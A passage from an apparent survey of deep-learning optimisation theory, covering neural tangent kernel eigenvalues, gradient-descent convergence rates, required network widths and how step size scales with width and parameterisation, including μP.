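n e^(−Ω(d)) + n² exp(−Ω(d n^(−2/(r−0.5)))).

The proof compares the kernel with the matrix of r-th powers (xᵢ·xⱼ)ʳ. For inputs of length 1, this matrix has 1s on its diagonal. In high dimension, the inner products between different inputs are around 1/√d, so the off-diagonal entries are around d^(−r/2), and those in each row add up to much less than 1 once d^(r/2) is well above n. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, each eigenvalue differs from 1 by at most one of these row sums, so none is near zero.

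A larger r lowers the failure probability but also weakens the bound. If n = d², the second failure term vanishes for large d only with r ≥ 6, and μ₆² is about 0.002, so "order 1" can still mean a small number. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) proves a bound with the same failure probability for a related kernel, without hidden factors that depend on depth.

The effect on the step count is very large. The table leaves out constants and log(1/ε). It uses n = 1,000 and φ = 0.1, and for the random inputs it also uses d = 100 and λ0 of order 1.

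| Step size | Steps | Inputs φ apart, worst case | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ0/n² | n²/λ0² | n⁶/φ² = 10²⁰ | n² = 10⁶ |
| 1/‖H∞‖ | ‖H∞‖/λ0 | n³/φ = 10¹⁰ | n/d = 10 |

Published eigenvalue bounds depend on the parameterisation, so it should be checked before a bound is used in such a formula. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) surveys these bounds and lists one of order m + d under standard parameterisation and one of order 1 under NTK parameterisation. The larger value doesn't mean faster training, because the largest eigenvalue also grows with the width and forces a smaller step.

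### The objection of Su and Yang

In many applications the number of examples grows while the input dimension stays fixed. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, show that the guaranteed rate then tends to zero. They use the mean loss, so their kernel matrix is H∞/n, up to the error from finite width. As n grows, its eigenvalues approach those of a fixed integral operator, which averages a function over the input distribution, weighted by the kernel. The operator's eigenvalues form an infinite sequence that tends to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix also tends to zero. Su and Yang also plot this decline for uniform inputs in 5 to 20 dimensions, with n up to 1,000.

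Some of this decline is a matter of convention. The n eigenvalues of H∞ add up to n/2, so the smallest eigenvalue of H∞/n is at most 1/(2n) on any dataset. A larger step can't make up for that, because with a fixed input distribution the largest eigenvalue of H∞/n settles at a positive constant, which caps the step size. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest doesn't depend on the convention, and it grows at least in proportion to n. The closest pairs of inputs make it grow faster. For uniform inputs in five dimensions, the bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues put the ratio between n^1.5 and n², or roughly 30,000 to a million for n = 1,000.

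Adding depth only partly helps. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that more data also drives the smallest eigenvalue to zero for deep networks of fixed depth. If the dataset is fixed and the depth grows, however, the normalised kernel approaches a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ¼ everywhere else. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is ¾ and the largest is ¾ + n/4, so the ratio of largest to smallest is 1 + n/3. This ratio still grows with n, but close pairs of inputs no longer increase it, provided the depth is well above the order of 1/φ.

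The objection is correct about the guarantee, but training itself does not necessarily get slower as data are added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls λ0 a worst-case training-speed parameter, and most labels are not the worst case.

### Splitting the residual by eigenvector

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the unit eigenvectors of H∞, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ = λ0. If the kernel stays fixed, as in the two-input example, and the outputs start at zero, the initial residual is y, and after T steps

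‖r(T)‖² = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2T) (vᵢ·y)².

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that the formula gives ‖r(T)‖ for the two-layer ReLU network at every step, with an error of at most ε. This bounds ‖r(T)‖ from both above and below, whereas the earlier theorems give only an upper bound. The proof needs a small random initialisation, so that the outputs start near zero, and a width that grows as a power of 1/ε. It still assumes λ0 > 0.

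With eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 and a step size of ½, each step multiplies the three squared components of the error by 0.25, 0.9025 and about 0.999. The table gives the number of steps until the squared error falls to 1% and to 0.01% of its initial value.

| Share of ‖y‖² on each eigenvector | Steps to 1% | Steps to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9.9%, 0.1% | 24 | 2,303 |
| one third each | 3,506 | 8,110 |
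| 0%, 0%, 100% | 4,605 | 9,209 |

A bound based on λ0 alone gives the step counts in the last row for all three. With the labels in the first row, training reaches 1% almost 200 times sooner than those counts. Most of this advantage is gone at 0.01%, because that target is below the 0.1% that lies in the slow direction.

Random labels behave like the middle row. If each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, (vᵢ·y)² has expected value 1 for every i, so each eigenvector gets an equal share on average. After T steps, the expected fraction of the squared error left is (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2T), roughly the fraction of eigenvalues below 1/(2ηT).

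Arora and colleagues tested this on two classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on two classes of CIFAR. They trained with the true labels, with random labels, and with the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue as the labels. The eigenvalues fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while the random ones were spread almost evenly. Training was fastest on the true labels and extremely slow on the worst-case ones, on both datasets. The eigenvalues and projections come from the data alone, so the formula predicted this order without any fitting to the training curves. (The same projections, divided by the eigenvalues, also enter their bound on test error.)

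The slowdown that Zhang and colleagues saw was a small constant factor, far smaller than the factor of 146 between the first two rows above. The two numbers don't conflict, because the three eigenvalues in those rows are invented, and Zhang and colleagues used SGD on networks that may not have stayed near their initialisation. For networks trained that way, the kernel can't be relied on to predict the precise slowdown.

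### A rate that does not depend on n

Su and Yang use the same idea to answer their own objection. Suppose the labels come from a function f* that lies entirely in the span of the operator's top eigenspaces, down to an eigenvalue λ, and let g be the gap between λ and the next distinct eigenvalue. With the mean loss and η = 1, a wide enough network satisfies

‖r(t)‖/√n ≤ (1 − ¾λ)ᵗ + 16√(2 log(2/δ))/(g√n)

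up to a chosen number of steps, with probability at least 1 − 3δ. If f* is only close to that span, a term proportional to the distance is added. Both λ and g are properties of f* and the input distribution, so the rate no longer falls as the dataset grows.

The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to zero, because the second term doesn't shrink with t. Its constant is also large. With λ = g = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and labels no larger than 1, the first term falls to 1/n after 178 steps for a million examples, but the second term is then 0.52. For a hundred million examples, the first term reaches 1/n after 237 steps, and the second is 0.05. The theorem is useful for its scaling, because the floor on the mean squared error falls as 1/n. As long as the estimation error is no smaller than that, training past the floor would do little to reduce the error on new data.

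For classification there is another way around λ0, which is to assume a kernel margin γ instead.

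## How wide the network must be

λ0 also appears in the width condition, at a higher power than in the step count. For the two-layer ReLU network, Du and colleagues require m = Ω(n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³)). They get this by comparing two distances: how far training moves each weight vector, and how far the weight vectors can move before the tangent kernel loses too much of its smallest eigenvalue. The distance moved shrinks as the network gets wider, while the distance allowed does not depend on the width.

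### How far the weights move

A step of gradient descent moves one neuron's weight vector by at most η√n‖r(k)‖/√m, where r = y − u is the residual. While the convergence bound holds, ‖r(k)‖ is at most (1 − ηλ0/2)^(k/2) ‖r(0)‖. The steps therefore form a geometric series, and adding them all up gives

distance moved ≤ 4√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0),

where u(0) lists the initial predictions. The step size cancels, because smaller steps are also more numerous. The target ε does not appear either, since the series has a finite sum even if training never stops. For gradient flow the same calculation gives a 2 in place of the 4. (The lemma in the paper has a 1, because its proof lets ‖r‖ decay at the rate that holds for ‖r‖². Only the constant is affected.)

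The network can fit the labels even if each neuron's weights hardly move. A neuron whose weights move by R changes the output by up to R/√m, so m neurons together can change it by up to √m R. If R is the bound above, this total change is 4√n ‖y − u(0)‖/λ0 for any width m.

### How far they can move

Suppose every weight vector stays within R of its starting point. A given neuron can then switch on or off for a given input with probability at most 0.8R. Each entry of the kernel involves two inputs, so its expected change is at most 1.6R. Du and colleagues bound the norm of the whole change by the sum of its n² entries, which by Markov's inequality is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability 1 − δ. The smallest eigenvalue starts at ¾λ0 or more and has to stay above λ0/2, so it can lose λ0/4. This allows

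R = 0.16 δλ0/n².

The bound on weight movement assumes that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero, and the bound on that eigenvalue assumes that the weights move little. For gradient flow, the proof avoids this circularity by considering the first time some weight vector reaches distance R from its initial value. The eigenvalue bound holds until then, so the movement bound applies. If the movement bound is less than R, no weight vector can reach that distance.

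Setting the distance moved below the distance allowed gives

m = Ω(n⁵ ‖y − u(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²)).

The required width grows as n⁶ and 1/δ³ because the initial squared error is O(n/δ). For n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, n⁶/λ0⁴ is 10²². Choosing δ = 0.01 multiplies this by a million, and the constants multiply it by a further factor in the hundreds. Even at a width of 10²², each weight vector starts with a length of about √d and moves a distance of less than 10⁻⁶.

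Nearly all of this width is needed to keep the kernel stable during training. Du and colleagues need only m = Ω((n²/λ0²) log(n/δ)), or about 10⁹ in the example, to make the initial kernel close to H∞. Zhu's computed constants also require far more width for stability during training than for the initial kernel.

Du and colleagues also measured the movement, using 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. In wider networks, a smaller fraction of the neuron–input pairs had switched after a given number of steps, and the largest distance any weight vector had moved was smaller. Both trends agree with the proof, although the experiment doesn't test its exponents.

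The width bound grows faster than n⁶ if λ0 falls as n grows. For uniform inputs in five dimensions, the eigenvalue bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues put λ0 between roughly 1/n and 1/√n. The factor 1/λ0⁴ is then between n² and n⁴, which brings the width bound to between n⁸ and n¹⁰.

### Counting all the weights together

Some of the exponent comes from bounding the kernel's change by the sum of its entries. It is better to work with J, the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ). If at most a fraction s of the neurons switch on any one input, then

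‖J − J(0)‖² ≤ s‖X‖²,

where ‖X‖² is again the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ and is at most n. The kernel survives if s‖X‖² is a small fraction of λ0. Since s is of order R, the requirement on R improves from n²R to at most nR, and the width falls to n⁴/λ0⁴, which is 10¹⁶ in the example. (This needs a bound on s for all inputs at once, so Markov's inequality has to give way to a sharper one.)

The movement bound is also loose, because it adds up the largest possible gradients. Under gradient flow, the weights as a whole move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, while ‖r‖ falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Each unit of distance therefore lowers ‖r‖ by ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖, which is at least √(λ0/2). The whole path can be no longer than

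D = √(2/λ0) ‖r(0)‖.

Combining the separate bounds for the m neurons would give 2√n ‖r(0)‖/λ0, which is 141 times as long in the example.

A bound on the total leaves open how the neurons share the movement. Pick a threshold τ. At most D²/τ² neurons can move farther than τ, and about 0.8τm neurons start close enough to the switching point of a given input for a move of τ to matter. The two counts balance when τ³ is about D²/m, so s is of order (D²/m)^(1/3). With D² of order n/λ0, the kernel survives if

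m = Ω(n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴).

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove this condition for ReLU. It is no better than n⁴/λ0⁴ when ‖X‖² is as large as n, but for random inputs with n between d and a constant times d², it becomes n⁴/d³. For n = 1,000 and d = 100, that is a million neurons, ignoring constants.

### Smooth activations

Most of the remaining width is needed because the ReLU has a kink. When the weights move by R, the ReLU's slope stays the same for most neurons but jumps between 0 and 1 for a fraction of order R. With a smooth activation, the slope changes by order R in every neuron, so the squared change in J, averaged over neurons, is of order R² instead of R, which is far smaller when R is small.

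The proof for smooth activations can use second derivatives and needs no count of switches. Replace the ReLU with a function φ whose second derivative is at most B in size, such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). The second derivative of f with respect to wᵣ is

aᵣ φ″(wᵣ·x) xxᵀ/√m,

and there are no cross terms between neurons. The full matrix of second derivatives therefore has norm at most B/√m. Along a path of length D, J changes by at most B‖X‖D/√m. Keeping this below a small fraction of √λ0 requires

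m = Ω(n‖X‖²/λ0²),

which is at most 10⁸ for n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1. For the same kind of random inputs as before, it reduces to md ≥ Cn². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi stress that this condition counts weights instead of neurons. With d = 100, it gives 10,000 neurons with a million weights between them. If the inputs are random and n is at most d, a width of order n is enough.

### Exponential depth and how to avoid it

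In a deep network, a change in an early layer affects all the later ones. Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, analyse full gradient descent on all the weights of a network with L hidden layers and a smooth activation. They track only the part of the tangent kernel from the last hidden layer. The other parts have no negative eigenvalues, so ignoring them can only make the guaranteed rate slower. Let λ_L be the smallest eigenvalue of the tracked part at infinite width.

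If each layer can multiply a perturbation by a constant, L layers can multiply it by 2^(O(L)). For fully connected networks, the width and the step size both have to compensate:

m = Ω(2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ_L⁴), T = O(2^(O(L)) (n²/λ_L²) log(1/ε)),

leaving out terms in m with lower powers of n. With a single hidden layer, the smooth activation lowers the power of n from 6 to 4.

A residual network avoids the exponential factor. Each of its layers adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it:

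x_h = x_(h−1) + (c/(L√m)) φ(W_h x_(h−1)).

Each layer now multiplies a perturbation by at most 1 + O(1/L), so the product over L layers is bounded by a constant. For example, (1 + 1/L)^L is below 2.72 for every L, while a factor of 2 per layer gives 2^L, which is about 10¹⁵ at L = 50. The leading term of the required width is n⁴/(λ_L⁴L⁶), and the number of steps is of order (n²/(λ_L²L²)) log(1/ε).

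Both bounds grow with depth once the dependence of λ_L on L is included. The 1/L in front of the correction puts a factor of 1/L² into λ_L, and substituting λ_L = μ/L² gives a width of n⁴L²/μ⁴ and a step count of n²L²/μ² times log(1/ε). The paper's comparison with related work lists n⁴L² for the width but only n² for the steps, whereas the theorem gives n²L² for the steps under the same substitution.

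Du, Lee and colleagues don't claim that fully connected networks need exponential width, and they suggest that a careful initialisation may avoid it for ReLU. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) prove that such an initialisation does avoid it in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They draw the hidden weights with variance 2/m, so that on average each layer's weights double the squared length of the input and the ReLU then halves it. A single layer can still stretch some inputs by a factor of about 2, and multiplying these worst cases over L layers would give 2^L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show instead that any run of consecutive layers stretches a vector by at most O(√L), even after small changes to the weights.

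### From n²⁴ to n⁸

The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues says only that the width must be polynomial in n, L and 1/φ, where φ is now the smallest distance between two training inputs. The explicit powers are in the proof, which again compares two distances. Leaving out logarithms, and for a network with one output, the weights move by at most n³/(φ√m), and the argument works up to a distance of φ³/(n⁹L⁶). Therefore

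m = Ω̃(n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸), T = O((n⁶L²/φ²) log(1/ε)).

Other papers sometimes cite a different width for this result. For example, Du, Lee and colleagues quote n³⁰L³⁰ log²(1/ε). Allen-Zhu and colleagues say their first version had a factor of log²(1/ε), which they later removed.

Zou and Gu lower the required width to Ω̃(n⁸L¹²/φ⁴) and the number of steps to O((n²L²/φ) log(1/ε)). Making their changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

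- **The allowed distance.** In the earlier proof, the term for switching neurons contains the norm of the gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues replace this norm by its largest possible value, but they replace the norm in the progress term by its smallest. Their lower bound on the gradient already holds up to a distance of φ^(3/2)/(n^(9/2)L⁶). If the descent argument compares the gradient with itself, it works up to that distance too, and the power of n in the width falls from 24 to 15.
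- **The path length (their Lemma 4.2).** A step lowers the loss in proportion to η‖∇L‖² and moves the weights by η‖∇L‖. The distance moved in a step is therefore at most a constant times the drop in the square root of the loss. These drops add up to at most the initial value, as in the gradient-flow argument for two layers. This lowers the power from 15 to 12.
- **The gradient bound (their Lemma 4.1).** For each training input, some neurons have weight vectors almost orthogonal to the signal that reaches them, and these neurons are likely to have large gradients. Allen-Zhu and colleagues count such neurons for one input only. Zou and Gu show that the corresponding regions for different inputs do not overlap, so they can count the neurons for all n. The lower bound on ‖∇L‖² becomes n times larger, and the power of n falls from 12 to 8.

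The same ideas explain the faster training. Comparing overshoot with progress in terms of the same gradient allows a step size n³/φ times larger, much as it did for Wu, Du and Ward in the two-layer case. The better gradient bound accounts for the remaining factor of n in the speedup.

For n = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and L = 10, the required width falls from 10⁹² to 10⁴⁰ and the step count from 10²² to 10⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one hidden layer, the new bound still requires a width of 10²⁸, compared with 10²² for Du and colleagues if λ0 is also 0.1. Zou and Gu's advantage for two layers again depends on replacing λ0 with its worst-case value, φ/n². Under SGD, the power of n in their width bound for deep networks rises to 17.

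### Widths quadratic or linear in n

Several later papers lower the power of n much further. According to *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), Song and Yang reached a width of order n² for two-layer networks without assuming a smooth activation. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) also gives n². *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) notes these quadratic claims but presents its own n³ log³(n/δ) as the mildest condition without additional assumptions. The width it requires also grows as the smallest angle between inputs shrinks.

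With a smooth activation, *Subquadratic Overparameterization* requires only about n^(3/2) weights in total. For n = 1,000, that is about 32,000 weights, compared with a million under the condition md ≥ n². The width is then linear in n if d is at least of order √n. *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) obtains a width linear in n and independent of depth for deep residual networks with a smooth activation and the squared loss. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) claims that a width linear in n is enough for deep ReLU networks.

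The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and lower-order terms, and the step counts also leave out log(1/ε). A dash marks a result listed only for its width.

| Result | Network | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | n⁶/λ0⁴ | n²/λ0² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two layers, ReLU | n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴ | ‖X‖²/λ0 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two layers, smooth | n‖X‖²/λ0² | ‖X‖²/λ0 |
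| *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* | Two layers, ReLU, very high input dimension | n³ | Depends on the data |
| Song and Yang | Two layers, no smoothness assumption | n² | – |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* | Two layers, smooth, d at least √n | n | Depends on the data |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | Deep, fully connected, smooth | 2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ_L⁴ | 2^(O(L)) n²/λ_L² |
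| Du, Lee and colleagues | Deep, residual, smooth | n⁴/(λ_L⁴L⁶) | n²/(λ_L²L²) |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU, inputs φ apart | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | n⁶L²/φ² |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU, inputs φ apart | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | n²L²/φ |
| *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* | Deep, residual, smooth | n | – |

Stating the required width as a power of n alone means treating λ0 and similar properties of the data as constants. This is reasonable for random inputs whose dimension grows with n, but not when the dataset grows but the input dimension stays fixed.

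A 2026 theorem for general architectures beyond the near-initialisation regime has a weaker width condition but guarantees only a stationary point. Another 2026 theorem, by Zhou and colleagues, needs a width that grows with ηT. For classification, a kernel margin can reduce the required width to a power of log n.

### What width is necessary

These widths are all sufficient, and counting weights gives a lower bound on the width needed. A two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights has md trainable weights. Its n outputs are piecewise linear in those weights, so the outputs it can produce lie in finitely many flat pieces of dimension at most md. If md < n, almost every list of n labels lies outside these pieces. Fitting arbitrary labels therefore requires m ≥ n/d, which is 10 neurons for n = 1,000 and d = 100. The convergence proofs need the same minimum width because they require the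 tangent kernel's eigenvalues to be positive. The kernel is a matrix of inner products between n vectors of length md, so it has a zero eigenvalue if md < n.

Training seems to succeed not far above this limit. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained small two-layer networks on 100 random inputs with random labels, varying the width and the input dimension up to 25. They counted a run as successful if the error ‖r‖ fell below 0.25% of ‖y‖ within 15,000 steps. For both softplus and ReLU, the switch from failure to success followed the curve md = n closely, and even more closely with 200 inputs. This evidence covers only random data, and closely spaced inputs with different labels could need more neurons.

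Theory partly supports this threshold. Du and colleagues cite a result by Soudry and Carmon that if md ≥ n, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. This does not guarantee that gradient descent finds such a minimum, because it could instead approach a point where the loss is not differentiable.

Training only the output weights, with the hidden weights fixed at their random values, gives a simple benchmark for the sufficient widths. This problem is convex, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that a solution with zero loss exists once m is of order n, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the data. Theorems with widths of n² or more therefore use more neurons than are needed to fit the data by training the output weights alone. Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels with far fewer neurons than images, so a complete explanation of their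 result has to account for training the hidden weights.

Having enough weights does not guarantee fast training in a deep network. Shamir proved in 2018 that a linear network with L layers, in which the input, the output and every hidden layer have dimension 1, needs at least exp(Ω(L)) steps from a standard random start. Such a network computes f(x) = w_L ⋯ w₁x, so it can represent any linear function of one variable. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other weights, which is tiny at the start when the network is deep. The logarithm of a standard Gaussian's absolute value averages −0.635, so a product of 50 of them is typically around 10⁻¹⁴, and the first steps barely change the weights.

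Widening the layers removes the problem. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent on a deep linear network needs only O(κ log(1/ε)) steps to come within ε of the lowest attainable loss, if the width is

m = Ω̃(L r κ³ d_out).

Here r is the rank of the input data, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ, and d_out is the number of outputs. The step count is the same as for ordinary linear regression and does not grow with depth. The width bound includes a factor of L to keep signals from fading or exploding across the layers. With suitable scaling, a random layer of width m preserves the squared length of a vector up to a relative error of about √(2/m). Over L layers the errors build up to about √(2L/m), which stays small if m is much larger than L.

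Du and Hu conclude that wide layers are necessary for optimising deep models. Shamir's lower bound supports this only for linear networks of width 1 with that initialisation, and Du and Hu mention adaptive gradients and skip connections as other possible remedies. They leave open whether the width has to grow as fast as in their condition.

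## When the number of steps grows with width

The step counts given so far for full gradient descent do not contain the width m, but other published bounds do, and one for regression grows as m³. Most of the difference comes from the step size η. The largest usable η depends on the parameterisation (how outputs, initial weights and step sizes scale with width) and on how tightly the proof bounds the gradients.

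### The effect of the output scale

Take the two-layer ReLU network again, but multiply its output by m^(−a) instead of 1/√m:

f(x) = m^(−a) Σᵣ sᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x).

The initial weights are still of order one. The fixed random signs are now sᵣ, because a is the exponent. An active neuron has gradient m^(−a)sᵣx, so each entry of the tangent kernel is m^(−2a) times a sum over m neurons. As long as few neurons switch, one step of gradient descent changes the predictions by

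u(k+1) − u(k) = ηHr ≈ η m^(1−2a) H∞ r.

Width m and step size η affect training only through the product η m^(1−2a), which equals η when the output scale is 1/√m. Training diverges if the product exceeds 2/‖H∞‖. When the product is far below that threshold, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the product.

With a = 1/2 the product is η, so with a constant step size the number of steps does not depend on m. With a = 0 the product is ηm, so the step size has to shrink as 1/m, but the number of steps still does not depend on m. The case a = 1 is called mean-field scaling because the output is an average over the neurons. The product is then η/m, and with a constant step size the number of steps grows in proportion to m. Raising η in proportion to m removes this growth.

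For the two inputs 60° apart, the table shows how many steps are needed to reduce the squared error in the slow direction by a factor of a million, with the kernel held fixed.

| Output scale | Step size η | Steps at m = 1,000 | Steps at m = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| a = 0 | 1/m | 18 | 18 |
| a = 0 | 1 | Diverges | Diverges |
| a = 1 | 1 | 20,720 | 82,890 |
| a = 1 | m | 18 | 18 |

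With a = 0 and weights of order one, the untrained outputs have size √m, so reaching an absolute target adds log m to the logarithm in the step count. Smaller initial weights avoid this. With a = 1, the kernel does not stay fixed. Each neuron must move a distance of order m^(a−1) to change the output by an amount of order one, and this distance shrinks with width for a = 0 and a = 1/2 but not for a = 1. The number of steps for a = 1 still grows in proportion to m, because each neuron must move a distance of order one and each step moves it by only about η/m.

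### Recognising the case in a theorem

The speed of training depends on the step size multiplied by the size of the kernel, so the step size in a theorem means little by itself. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) states that the product of the learning rate and the tangent kernel must stay of order one as the width grows. If the product diverges, the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall. A reader can check a theorem by computing ‖∇f(x)‖², a diagonal entry of the kernel, for one input at random initialization and multiplying it by the stated η. If the result does not depend on the width m, the width has no effect on the speed of training.

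Zou and Gu provide a good test. Their step size for gradient descent is of order 1/(L²m) for a network with one output, which looks as if wider networks must train more slowly. Yet their step count, O(n²L² log(1/ε)/φ), has no m in it. They draw the hidden weights with variance 2/m and the output weights vᵣ with variance of order one. For one hidden layer, write wᵣ = √(2/m) gᵣ, where gᵣ is a standard Gaussian vector. The network becomes

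f(x) = √(2/m) Σᵣ vᵣ max(0, gᵣ·x),

which has the 1/√m scale of Du and colleagues. A step of size η in wᵣ is the same as a step of size ηm/2 in gᵣ. So η = 1/m in Zou and Gu's convention is a step size of ½ in the other one, at any width. The initial outputs are of order one too, so no log m appears.

Experiments from the same period use both conventions. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) reports that the largest stable step size falls as 1/width in the standard scheme and stays constant in the NTK scheme, which has the 1/√m factors in the network itself. Most of its experiments use the NTK scheme so that the same step size can be used for a family of networks. *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (2020) extrapolates the settings of a width-128 network trained on 1,000 images to larger widths. The final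 test loss converges under the NTK, mean-field and intermediate scalings, but not under the default scaling.

In some theorems the step count grows with m whatever the output scale. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020) study SGD for every a between ½ and 1 in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*. They set η = α/m^(2−2a), for a constant α, and run mt steps to reach training time t. The product η m^(1−2a) is then α/m for every a. Reaching t = 5 takes 5,000 steps at m = 1,000 and 20,000 at m = 4,000. They need steps this small for the path of SGD to approach a smooth curve as the width grows. At a = ½, full gradient descent can use a step m times larger, so the growth in step count comes from their limiting procedure.

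Their choice does allow a fair comparison between scalings, because the predictions start moving at about the same speed for every a. In single-layer networks of 100 to 3,000 neurons trained on MNIST, training and test accuracy rose steadily as a increased from 0.5 to 1. Their expansion suggests that this is because the random part of the output left over from initialisation has a variance of order m^(1−2a), which is smallest for a = 1.

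Theorems for mean-field scaling can also avoid the growth by including the factor m in the step size. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (2024) uses a step size of ηm, and its bounds under that scaling do not depend on the number of neurons.

### Growth that comes from the proof

In the fixed-kernel model, gradient descent with a well-chosen constant step size needs about (‖H‖/λ_min(H)) log(1/ε) steps, where λ_min(H) is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The factor m^(1−2a) multiplies both eigenvalues, so it cancels in the ratio. So in the near-initialisation regime, full gradient descent doesn't need more steps in a wider network, whatever the output scale. If a bound for that regime grows with m, it does so because of the step size it uses.

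This is consistent with an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which wider networks converged faster when trained on random inputs for 100 epochs at one fixed step size. They attribute the faster convergence to a more stable kernel with a larger smallest eigenvalue.

A proof can require a tiny step size only because it overestimates the gradient. Consider an m × m layer whose random weights have variance 1/m. It stretches any vector by a factor of at most about 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about √m. This norm is also a valid bound on the stretching and is often easier to control during training, but a proof that uses it overestimates the squared gradient by a factor of m/4 for each such layer. With one such layer, the proof's step size is 250 times too small at m = 1,000 and 1,000 times too small at m = 4,000. The overestimate alone makes the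 guaranteed number of steps four times larger at the second width.

To find out whether growth in a bound is of this kind, one can compute the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at a few widths and compare it with the theorem's step size. If η‖H‖ falls as the network widens while the ratio ‖H‖/λ_min(H) stays level, a larger step size would remove the growth. (This is a test for full gradient descent. Zou and Gu's bound for SGD has a factor of log m, which is 6.9 at m = 1,000 and 8.3 at m = 4,000, and there the sampling noise also limits the step.)

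Better gradient bounds have already removed large factors from step counts. For example, Zou and Gu replaced n⁶ with n². For networks whose weights leave the neighbourhood of their initialisation, *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) derives a step size that depends on the depth, the input dimension and the narrowest layers, but not on the largest width. However, the theorem only guarantees that training gets near a stationary point.

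### Steps and total arithmetic

Even when the number of steps does not depend on m, a wide network takes more computation to train than a narrow one because each step takes more computation. In the two-layer network, computing the n outputs takes about nmd multiplications, and computing the gradients takes about as many more. With n = 1,000 and d = 100, a step of full gradient descent takes 2 × 10⁸ multiplications at m = 1,000 and 8 × 10⁸ at m = 4,000. In a deep network, most of the weights are in m × m matrices, so the computation per step grows as m², and increasing m from 1,000 to 4,000 multiplies it by 16.

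If the number of steps also grows in proportion to m, as it does under mean-field scaling with a constant η, quadrupling the width multiplies the total computation by 16 for a two-layer network and by 64 for a deep one. The required width also affects the total. Du and colleagues' condition gave a width of 10²² for n = 1,000, and a single step at that width with d = 100 would take 2 × 10²⁷ multiplications.

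People who train large language models often use more steps for wider networks. A common rule sets the amount of training text at 20 tokens, or word pieces, per weight. At fixed depth the number of weights grows as m², so at a fixed batch size the number of steps does too. Going from a width of 1,000 to 4,000 then takes 16 times as many steps and 16 times as much arithmetic per step, or 256 times as much arithmetic in total. The number of steps grows because people choose to train on more data, not because gradient descent fits a given dataset more slowly.

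### The maximal-update parameterisation

Searching for a good step size takes a lot of compute when the network is wide. Yang and Hu designed the maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, so that each step still changes every layer's activations by an amount of order one as the network widens. The best step size should then approach a constant as width grows, so practitioners can tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

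Calculating the kernel layer by layer shows how this works. Consider a deep network whose hidden matrices have weights of variance 1/m. The output weights also have variance 1/m in the standard parameterisation, but 1/m² in μP. Each weight matrix adds a term to the kernel, equal to the squared length of the matrix's input times the squared length of the gradient with respect to its output. The first factor is of order m, except at the first layer, where the matrix's input is the network's input. The second factor is of order one in the standard parameterisation and 1/m in μP, except at the output layer, where it is 1 in both.

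| Layer | Kernel part, standard | Kernel part, μP | Step size in μP (SGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/m | η·m |
| Hidden | m | 1 | η |
| Output | m | m | η/m |

With one step size for all layers, the standard parameterisation needs η of order 1/m to keep η times the largest part bounded, and the first layer then contributes almost nothing. In μP, each part times its step size is of order one. The first row is mean-field scaling with the step size raised in proportion to m.

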